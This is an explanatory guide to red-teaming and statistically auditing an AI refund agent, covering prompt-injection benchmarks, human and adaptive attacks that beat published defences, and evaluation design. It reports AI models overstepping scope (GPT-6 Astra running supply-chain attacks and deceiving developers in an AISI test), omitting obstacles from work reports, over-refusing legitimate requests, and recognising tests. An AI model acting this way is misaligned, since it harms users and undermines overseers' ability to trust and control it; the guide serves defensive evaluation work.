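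The red team also has to define the attacker's position. In a direct attack, the attacker gives the agent its task. In an indirect attack, the attacker hides text in something the agent reads while working for somebody else. The refund agent faces both, because a dishonest customer can write to it and a dishonest courier can put instructions in the delivery note on an honest customer's order. Attackers also differ in what they know. A customer sees only the agent's reply and whether the money arrives, but a former employee may remember the system prompt.

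Each run should start from a fresh copy of the database and memory, because a refund left over from the previous run could change the result. The checking software then compares the payment records from before and after the run. The agent's reply is weaker evidence, because an agent can pay a forbidden refund and then write a refusal, or promise a refund that it never requests.

Two control runs help interpret a failed attack. The first gives the agent the same task without the attack, to confirm that it still does its job, since an agent that refused every request would resist every attack but be useless. The second gives the agent the attacker's goal as a plain instruction from its operator. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes this control as a baseline for what an attack could achieve under ideal conditions. If the agent can't complete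 the harmful task even when its operator asks, the attack may have failed only because the agent wasn't capable enough, and it could succeed against a more capable model.

### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) implements most of this procedure as reusable software. It simulates four settings, each with tools and a stored state, such as an inbox or a bank balance, that the tools can read and change. Each setting has user tasks, which the agent is supposed to do, and injection tasks, which the attacker wants it to do. The test cases pair every user task with every injection task in the same setting.

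| Setting | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office e-mail, calendar and files | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messaging) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The researchers put the attacker's text only where an outsider could plausibly write. Each user task comes with the sequence of tool calls needed to solve it, so they can put the attack in data that the agent will read. Otherwise, an agent that never opened the file containing the attack would count as having resisted it.

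A short program scores each case by inspecting the state, for example by checking whether money reached the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a judge model (a language model that scores the run) because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

AgentDojo reports three rates. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted. The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. If the tester tries several attacks, a case counts as broken when any of them works, which approximates an attacker who picks the best attack for each case.

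In 2024, the models tested completed less than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and adding a separate detector cut this to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often tried to follow the injected instructions but failed to complete the attacker's task. The second control run is meant to expose such failures, which can be mistaken for resistance to the attack.

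AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 combinations, and other test sets cover what it leaves out. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDyn uses longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so a guardrail that blocks every instruction in outside data will score badly. The refund agent faces a similar situation, because customers' e-mails consist largely of requests it ought to follow. AgentHarm makes the user the attacker and measures whether the agent refuses openly malicious tasks such as fraud.

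### What thousands of human attackers achieved

A fixed test set contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of, and one way to find others is to pay people to look for them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with AISI and several model developers as sponsors. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models. The agents' names were hidden and their tools were simulated. Each of the 44 scenarios had a defined harm, such as disclosing another patient's medical records, and entrants could revise their attacks after seeing the agent's response.

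The entrants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its rules repeatedly. The prize pool of $171,800 works out to less than $3 for each success.

Those totals imply that 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but Zou and colleagues give an overall attack success rate of 12.7%. They divide successes by user sessions, and one session can evidently contain several attempts. If an audit report gives an attack success rate without the denominator, readers could misjudge it by a factor of about four.

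Indirect attacks, which were hidden in data, succeeded far more often than direct requests, in 27.1% of sessions compared with 5.7%. For prohibited actions, the category closest to a forbidden refund, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. An auditor who tested the refund agent only by writing to it as a customer would probably miss the more dangerous route through attachments and delivery notes.

An automated system judged the entries first, and experts reviewed appeals. Appeals would correct some cases where the system missed a success, but entrants had no reason to appeal when it wrongly credited them with one. The published rates may therefore be somewhat high.

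The organisers then filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and kept 4,700 of them as a benchmark. A single attack from the benchmark produced a violation for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks produced violations for close to 100% of them on most models. The attacks also worked on two models that were not in the competition. Attacks that succeeded against the most resistant models were especially likely to work on others.

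This gap between 3.4% of attempts and 20% to 60% of behaviours is a problem for the retailer's criterion of fewer than 1 success in 100 attack e-mails. Most attempts in a competition are experiments that fail, but a real attacker who finds an e-mail that works will send it repeatedly, and its success rate may be far above 1%. The auditor should report both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of harmful outcomes that attackers reached within a stated number of attempts.

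### Attacks adapted to the defence

Competition entrants improvise against whatever agent they are given, while a more systematic attacker studies the defence and builds a search around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in this second way. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran existing kinds of attack in a loop that proposes a candidate, scores the result, keeps the best and tries again. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

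In the search version of the loop, a language model rewrites promising attacks, and the program keeps the rewrites that work best. The reinforcement-learning version trains the attacking model on its successes and failures. A third version uses the target model's internals to calculate changes to the attack, but Nasr and colleagues found this method unreliable for language models. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

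The table gives the search attack's results against the defences aimed at prompt injection in agents:

| Defence | How it works | Adapted attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | Over 90% |
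| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

AgentDojo's standard attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the first two defences, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%. An auditor who used only those attacks would have passed all three defences. Nasr and colleagues add that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often the easiest to break with new attacks, because developers design and train defences with the public attacks in mind.

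On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time. This suggests that an audit relying on automated attacks alone will miss some attacks that people can find. However, the comparison is between hundreds of people and one program, so it doesn't show that a single tester would do better than the program.

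These results overstate what an ordinary customer could do to the refund agent. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They also gave the attacker the filters' confidence scores, which the retailer would never show a customer. But the search beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, so keeping a defence secret isn't enough to protect the agent. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence, since they stop unsophisticated attacks cheaply.

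Model developers have begun to automate adaptive attacks against their own products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning against the agent in OpenAI's web browser. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can try it in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an e-mail in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf. OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that its human red-teamers had not found, and that some attacks took hundreds of steps.

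OpenAI then trained the agent to resist these attacks, so a good score against the same attacker would prove little afterwards. An outside auditor needs attacks that the developer did not train on.

The retailer can use the three sources of attack for different jobs. A fixed set is cheap and repeatable, so the retailer can run it after every change to check whether anything has got worse. Adapted attacks give better evidence of how well the agent resists attack. Human testers are the most expensive, and are most useful before launch or after a large redesign, when nobody yet knows the agent's weak points.

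### Prompt-injection results from 2026

Developers now publish prompt injection results for their own models, and the best scores have improved. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan benchmark results for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance that at least one attack succeeded rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Some rivals' rates reached 92%. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark.

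The setting in which an agent works can affect an attack's chance of success more than the choice of model does. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

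According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks arrived directly in the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. This matches the pattern in Gray Swan's competition the year before.

An agent that improves on one measure can also get worse on another. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark. On cyber-related coding tasks, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably, but it also refused more legitimate ones. If the refund agent became more suspicious in the same way, it would turn away more thieves but also more honest customers.

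Newer models aren't always more resistant, either. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's review of OpenAI's system card, quotes the company as saying that it adjusted both models' refusals after seeing jailbreak resistance get worse. The retailer can use published results to choose a model, but they come from the developers' own test agents, so they don't replace a test of the refund agent.

### Harm without an attacker

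Prompt-injection tests check whether outsiders can redirect an agent, but not what the agent will do when a legitimate instruction is hard to carry out. To test whether an agent will cause harm on its own initiative, the red team gives it a legitimate goal and a forbidden shortcut it could take, and sends no malicious text.

AISI ran such a test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published the results on 28 September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the simulation, in which models had a security task with a defined scope and the environment also contained simulated internet targets outside that scope. AISI counted how often each model completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%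 and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also created false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

Ambiguous instructions might have caused some of this behaviour, so AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on outside targets. An auditor can likewise clarify the agent's instructions and repeat the test. If the harm disappears, the retailer can reduce the risk by editing its prompt, although the agent could still ignore it.

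Astra often asked for permission before attacking and the other two models never did, which complicates the comparison between them. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A supervisor who answered "no" might have stopped some of Astra's attacks, so a red team should test the agent with a supervisor who refuses, one who approves and one who doesn't reply.

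AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity, so the rates describe the model's own behaviour, not that of the product customers receive. AISI thinks the main limitation is that a model may act differently if it notices signs of a simulation, though it thinks similar behaviour is possible outside one.

OpenAI, by contrast, says its own alignment evaluations show that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The two findings can both be true, because a model can break fewer rules across a wide range of tasks and still be worse in one kind of situation. An overall ranking is therefore of little help to a buyer judging a model for a particular use.

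A clean result needs similar caution. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to explain which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and to state that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. When a test was built matters because a test that existed during training may have influenced that training. A clean result is also more doubtful if the model can tell it is being tested, and according to material quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor.

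To test the refund agent without a hostile customer, the red team could tell it to clear every complaint by five o'clock and then make the order search fail. The harmful outcomes would be refunds without a matching order, or replies claiming that someone had checked an order when nobody had. The false claims deserve a separate check because OpenAI found the GPT-6.2 models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

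AISI drew on knowledge of earlier incidents and thinks the method could be used much more widely. It acknowledges that how to find failures no previous model has shown is still an open technical question.

### Automated behavioural audits

Writing every scenario by hand limits how many a red team can try. In an automated behavioural audit, an auditor model plays the user and the environment, the target acts as it would in service, and a judge model scores the trace. The auditor can invent a customer, answer the target's questions and make up the result of each tool call, so nobody has to build a working database of orders.

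Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool of this kind, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, and Petri's auditor model turns it into a conversation with the target. The auditor can return to an earlier point and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on a list of traits such as deception. In a trial covering 14 models and 111 starting descriptions, some models reported supposed wrongdoing to outsiders even when the act was plainly harmless, such as a company releasing clean water into the sea. A second version in January 2026 added scenarios and measures to make them more realistic.

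Petri varies the situation to discover what kinds of bad behaviour turn up. Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. It interprets the researcher's description of the behaviour, generates many scenarios that might provoke it, runs them and scores the results. In Anthropic's tests, Bloom distinguished ordinary models from models deliberately trained to have a quirk for nine out of ten quirks. An auditor of the refund agent could use Petri early on to look for unexpected behaviour, then use Bloom to measure, for example, how often the agent invents a reason for refusing a valid claim.

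Two older open-source tools concentrate on attacks. NVIDIA's Garak works like a network scanner, sending a model prompts from a library of known attack types and running a detector on each response. PyRIT, which Microsoft published in February 2024, lets testers combine converters that translate or disguise a prompt, strategies for multi-message attacks, and scorers that rate the responses. Microsoft said that in one exercise on a Copilot product, PyRIT let its team generate several thousand malicious prompts and score the responses in hours instead of weeks. Both tools mainly examine the text a system returns, so the auditor has to add a check on the payment records.

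AISI has used such simulations to test for sabotage. AI Tech Connect describes 270 scenarios that placed four models in a simulated AI company to see whether they would undermine safety research. The auditing model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, made up the tools' responses, drawing on eight real research codebases that AISI had rewritten to look like internal Anthropic projects. Using real code makes a simulation harder for the target to recognise.

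If the auditor model simulates the refund agent's payment software, the test can't show whether the real software would have blocked a payment. Debenedetti and colleagues also point out that an injection may fool the simulator as well as the agent. The retailer can avoid both problems by having a model play the customers while the real order search and payment software run in the test copy.

### How far to trust a judge model

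An auditor can confirm from payment records whether a refund went out, but needs people or a judge model to assess whether a reply misled the customer.

Researchers usually check a judge by having people score some of the same transcripts. For Bloom, Anthropic's researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the judge and the people ranked the transcripts in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5's correlation was 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, Opus 4.1's true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.7 and 0.9.

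A high correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate failure rate. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would still rank them perfectly. But if the audit counts any score of 7 or more as a failure, this judge would also fail transcripts that deserved a 5. The auditor therefore needs to know how often the judge wrongly fails a transcript and how often it wrongly passes one.

Suppose the judge catches 90% of misleading replies and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. If 1% of replies are misleading, it will flag 0.9% of all replies correctly and another 1.98% by mistake, or 2.88% in total. The auditor can correct for the judge's errors by estimating the failure rate as (flagged share − f) ÷ (s − f), where s is the share of failures the judge catches and f is the share of good runs it wrongly flags. Here that gives (2.88 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), or 1%. But if the judge's false-flag rate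 were really 2.5%, the same 2.88% would mean a failure rate of about 0.4%. When failures are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the false-flag rate, which the auditor can learn only by having people read many good transcripts.

Judge models are less reliable under attack. Nasr and colleagues warn that they can be manipulated like any other model, and that an automated attacker may learn to get its attempts marked as successful without causing the harm, so they checked all their attacks by hand. An auditor using a search attack on the refund agent should also check by hand every attempt that a judge model marks as successful.

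### Can prompt injection be fixed, or only reduced?

How to interpret a red team's results depends on whether a complete fix is possible. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, wants a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. He argues that a defence against prompt injection that works 99% of the time is not good enough, since no system built on a database would be safe if the fix for SQL injection were only that reliable.

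In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and OpenAI both said that such a remedy might never arrive. In the NCSC's article of 8 December, David C. calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he thinks developers can repair ordinary confused deputies but not this one. He warns buyers to beware of products that claim to stop prompt injection, and says that a task may not suit a language model if the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

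OpenAI and David C differ on where to put the effort. OpenAI expects its cycle of attacking and retraining to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. David C welcomes techniques that lower the odds of a successful attack, but gives priority to limits outside the model. Some outside experts quoted in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) described the risk as inherent in these systems rather than a defect.

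Later replies mostly argued about the comparison. In ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ accepts that the remedy for SQL injection won't work for prompt injection, but says developers can still learn from how the industry dealt with it. David C also draws on that history, pointing out that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had spent years building databases into websites without protection. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI compared prompt injection to the social engineering of human employees. Companies already limit how much damage a deceived employee can do, for instance by requiring a second signature on large payments.

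If a complete fix existed, an auditor could read the code to confirm that the developers had applied it everywhere, and would not need to estimate an attack success rate. Designs that restrict where untrusted data can flow offer something like a complete fix for particular outcomes, but not for everything the model might write. If the risk can only be reduced, a low attack success rate is one input to a decision about losses, along with the damage the worst successful attack would do.

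The evidence from adapted attacks favours the second approach for anything that depends on the model's response. That doesn't make every agent unsafe to use. A retailer might accept the occasional theft of £200, as it accepts shoplifting. A small but permanent chance that someone obtains every customer's address would be harder to justify, so that harm needs a limit outside the model.

David C passes on a simple rule for setting such limits, which came from a discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The refund agent breaks this rule by design, because it reads customers' e-mail and can pay refunds, which customers can't do themselves. To comply, the retailer could let the agent only request refunds, and have separate software compare each request with the order before paying. The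 auditor could then test that software with the model switched off.

Where the retailer keeps the model in charge, the red team also tests the retailer's monitoring. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an injection, and he suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack. The red team produces plenty of failed attempts anyway, so it can check with little extra work whether any of them raised an alert. If 500 attack e-mails reach the refund agent and nobody at the retailer notices, the auditor should report that as a finding even if no money was lost.

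## How many test runs a claim needs

If 500 attack e-mails produce no forbidden refund, the attacks' true success rate may still be above zero. An auditor can calculate how high it could plausibly be, and how many runs a stricter claim would need. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the test resembles the agent's real work, but both assumptions are often wrong for AI agents.

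### What a clean test shows

Suppose the refund agent fails in a fraction p of runs. The chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which all n runs would be clean only 5% of the time, the auditor solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in n cases use 3/n as the upper limit on its rate, with 95% confidence, provided n is above 30. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, n test runs would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

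| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day within that limit, at 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

For the 500 attack e-mails, the limit is 0.6%, which meets the retailer's criterion for attacks of the kinds in the test. Supporting a claim of at most one failure a day in ordinary traffic takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, or three days' worth of messages. This is feasible if software can check the outcomes from payment records, but a person spending a minute on each trace would need 500 hours.

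An auditor who wants 99% confidence has to replace the 3 with 4.6. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, suggests basing the standard on how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose approving an unsafe agent would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the auditor initially thinks the two equally likely. If an unsafe agent fails in 1% of runs and a safe one in 0.5%, she needs 915 clean runs. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, she needs 9,204. Kaur works for the research arm of APIsec, a security company, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

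A test with failures can still support a claim if it includes more runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing automated control policies, requires 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three to claim a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. For the refund agent's 1% limit at 95% confidence, the test needs 299 runs with no failures or 473 with one.

The auditor has to choose the number of runs before starting. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass a 299-run test 5% of the time. If the auditor responded to a single failure by extending the test to 473 runs, the agent's overall chance of passing would rise to about 8%.

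These limits are pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining them makes the result even more pessimistic. If each of the retailer's 400 agents passed 300 clean runs, any one of them could still have a failure rate near 1%. But they couldn't plausibly all have a rate that high, because the 120,000 runs would then have produced about 1,200 failures.

### When an attacker keeps trying

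An attacker needs only one success. If each try works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and a 95% chance in 300 tries.

The average success rate isn't enough for this calculation if some targets are weaker than others. For example, two agents could each resist 99% of single attacks, but the first has a 1% chance of failing in every scenario, while the second always fails in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest. After 100 tries at each scenario, an attacker will have broken about 63% of the first agent's scenarios but only 1% of the second's. Real agents fall somewhere in between. Single attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 100 tries would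 have succeeded in 99% of cases, but the measured rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was 63%.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), Feng, Liu and colleagues estimate this variation from a small test. They attack each harmful request n times and fit a curve to the spread of success rates. The curve's parameter α is smaller when more of the requests are very hard to break. The share of requests unbroken after N tries is roughly the share unbroken after n tries, multiplied by (n/N) to the power α. If 60% of requests survived 100 tries and α were 0.4, about 24% would survive 1,000. Using 100 tries per request, their forecasts for 1,000 tries were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average. They tested jailbreaks, so the accuracy may differ for agents that use tools.

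Repeated tries also create more chances for scoring errors. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the scorer only checked for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time when a judge model assessed the answers. Even a judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs would have an 87% chance of reporting at least one false success in 100 such runs.

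A limit calculated from ordinary traffic doesn't apply to attacks. After 30,000 genuine customer e-mails without a forbidden refund, the retailer can claim that ordinary mail rarely causes one. A particular hidden instruction might still cause one every time, and those e-mails wouldn't reveal it because no honest customer would send it.

Adaptive attacks are harder to count. According to Kaur, an expert who sends 100 attacks and revises each based on the last has run one trial, not 100. Another independent trial requires a different tester who starts from scratch.

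How strongly a failed campaign suggests that an agent is acceptable depends on how often the same methods break unsafe agents and acceptable ones. In an example from Kaur, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of acceptable ones, so its failure cuts the odds that the agent is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it also broke 85% of acceptable agents, its failure would cut those odds by a factor of only 1.5. The retailer could check the red team's skill by including a deliberately weakened copy of the refund agent among the team's targets.

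### Ten runs of one scenario are not ten tests

Suppose the auditor writes 30 scenarios and runs each ten times. Runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, because they share the same e-mail and order history. Statisticians measure this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than other runs and 1 if they always agree. With m runs per scenario, the total number of runs is worth about

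total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent runs. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 runs are worth 300 ÷ 5.5, or about 55. A clean result then gives an upper limit of roughly 5.5% instead of 1%. Kaur cautions that putting this reduced number into the formula for independent runs is only an approximation.

Repeating each scenario more times barely helps. A hundred runs of each would be equivalent to about 59 independent runs, and no amount of repetition could raise that above 60. Writing 300 different scenarios would help much more, provided they aren't minor rewordings of the same 30.

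The correlation varies between tests. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) assumes about 0.2 when planning a study of agents. At that value, the 300 runs would be worth about 107 independent runs. The auditor can't estimate ρ from a clean test, because every run has the same result. She can borrow a value from a similar agent that did fail or, most cautiously, count only the 30 scenarios, which gives a limit of about 10%.

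Reports often don't make clear what they are counting. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the scoring covered 1,640 responses, but the card doesn't give how many were harmful.

### Comparing two versions

After a change to the refund agent's instructions, the retailer may want to know whether failures have fallen from 5% to 3%. If they have, the auditor would expect 15 failures in 300 runs of the old version and 9 in 300 runs of the new one. A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in five even if the failure rate had not changed.

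Tests of this kind usually aim for 80% power, meaning that they detect a real change of the stated size four times out of five. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of runs for each version is about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. For 5% and 3%, this gives about 1,500 runs per version. A simpler rule from *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, gives nearly the same answer.

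The formula divides by the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) shows the same pattern for whole benchmarks, where detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine complete passes per agent and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Comparing two versions also takes more runs than showing that one version's rate is below a limit. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 runs per version, while 299 clean runs are enough to claim a rate below 1%.

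Running both versions on the same scenarios reduces the number of runs needed, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out. *OpenGameEval* (2026) tests agents on programming tasks in a game engine. With 84 tasks and 16 attempts at each, comparing two models task by task was enough to detect a typical difference of 9.2 percentage points. Comparing only the overall averages would have required a difference of 18.3 points.

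### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A failure that occurs once in a million messages would affect the refund agent about every 100 days, and ruling it out directly would take three million clean runs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a much smaller sample. They measure how close each input comes to causing a failure, even if it never does.

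The method first estimates the probability p that each test input produces the harmful output. It converts each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores. These often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. The researchers extend this line to the number of inputs expected in service.

Suppose that among 1,000 messages, the tenth-riskiest has a 0.01% chance of causing a forbidden refund and the riskiest has a 0.1% chance. These are roughly the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 levels. Extending a line through them gives a chance of about 0.6% for the riskiest message in 10,000 and 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

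Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes in that experiment, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A tenfold error in either direction is tolerable for deciding which agent to examine next, but not for certifying a limit of one failure a day.

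The forecast also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data and that the test inputs include the kinds that will be riskiest in service. A small sample can't confirm either assumption. If one customer message in 5,000 contains a long forwarded conversation, a sample of 1,000 will probably include none, even though the refund agent receives about two such messages a day. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt, or changes in the mix of inputs after launch.

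In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the chance that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all 11 models. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make its failures easier to forecast. This reduced the errors in their experiments, but the retailer can't do this to a model it rents.

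The number of runs is another obstacle for agents. A model's developer can calculate p for a specific sentence in one step, but the refund agent's outcome depends on several tool calls, so the auditor would have to estimate p by repeating the whole run. Testing 1,000 messages 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, more than the 30,000 needed to support the one-a-day claim directly, and 100 runs per message are too few to measure a probability of 0.01%. Jones and colleagues suggest saving runs by stopping early on inputs that are unlikely to be among the riskiest.

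*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an alternative that doesn't extrapolate. The researchers alter a model's internal computations so that harmful outputs become more common, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful reply, they count each occurrence as one-thousandth of an occurrence. This method requires access to the model's internals, which the retailer's auditor lacks.

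### What more runs can't fix

More runs reduce uncertainty about how the agent behaves in the test, but not about whether the test resembles real use. If the order search in the test copy always responds immediately, 30,000 clean runs provide no evidence about what the agent does when the search times out. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) calls this resemblance "ecological validity" and proposes that audits end in a restricted claim instead of a score. The refund agent's auditor can make the test more realistic by using real messages with personal details replaced and reproducing the delays and errors found in the live system's traces. She should list any remaining differences beside the result.

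A realistic test can still mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), from the training programme LASR Labs and AISI, collected 746 transcripts from tests and real use and asked 12 models which were which. A model's score is how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

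Those scores measure what models can recognise when asked, not what they notice unprompted or whether they act on it. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which models changed their behaviour once they judged that someone was observing their outputs, and another in which compliance differed by more than 1% in only five of 25 models.

If a model recognised 80% of the test runs as tests and always behaved well in those, only 60 of 300 clean runs would be informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 1% to about 5%. In practice, the auditor can't correct for this because she doesn't know how often recognition changes the model's behaviour. She can check how recognisable her test is by mixing its traces with real ones from the same agent and asking the model to separate them. If the model does no better than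 guessing, the clean result deserves more confidence.

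## What formal verification can and cannot prove about an agent

Test runs only sample an agent's behaviour, so the agent may still fail sometimes even after 30,000 clean runs. A formal proof covers every case, including messages nobody thought to test, but only within a mathematical model of the system. Engineers can prove useful things about the software that checks and carries out an agent's requests, but far less about the language model. They cannot prove that a system meets a requirement nobody can state precisely.

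### The parts of a proof

A proof about software has four parts. The system model describes mathematically what the software can do, and the specification states precisely what property the software should have. The assumptions cover whatever the system model leaves out. The checker is a program that confirms that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic.

Suppose the retailer wants to prove that its agent never refunds more than £200 without approval. The system model could describe the program that checks each request before payment. The specification would require every payment over £200 to have a recorded approval, and one assumption would be that no payment bypasses the program. The checker could be Lean, a programming language for writing both software and proofs about it. Nobody has to trust the proof's author, because Lean rejects any faulty step.

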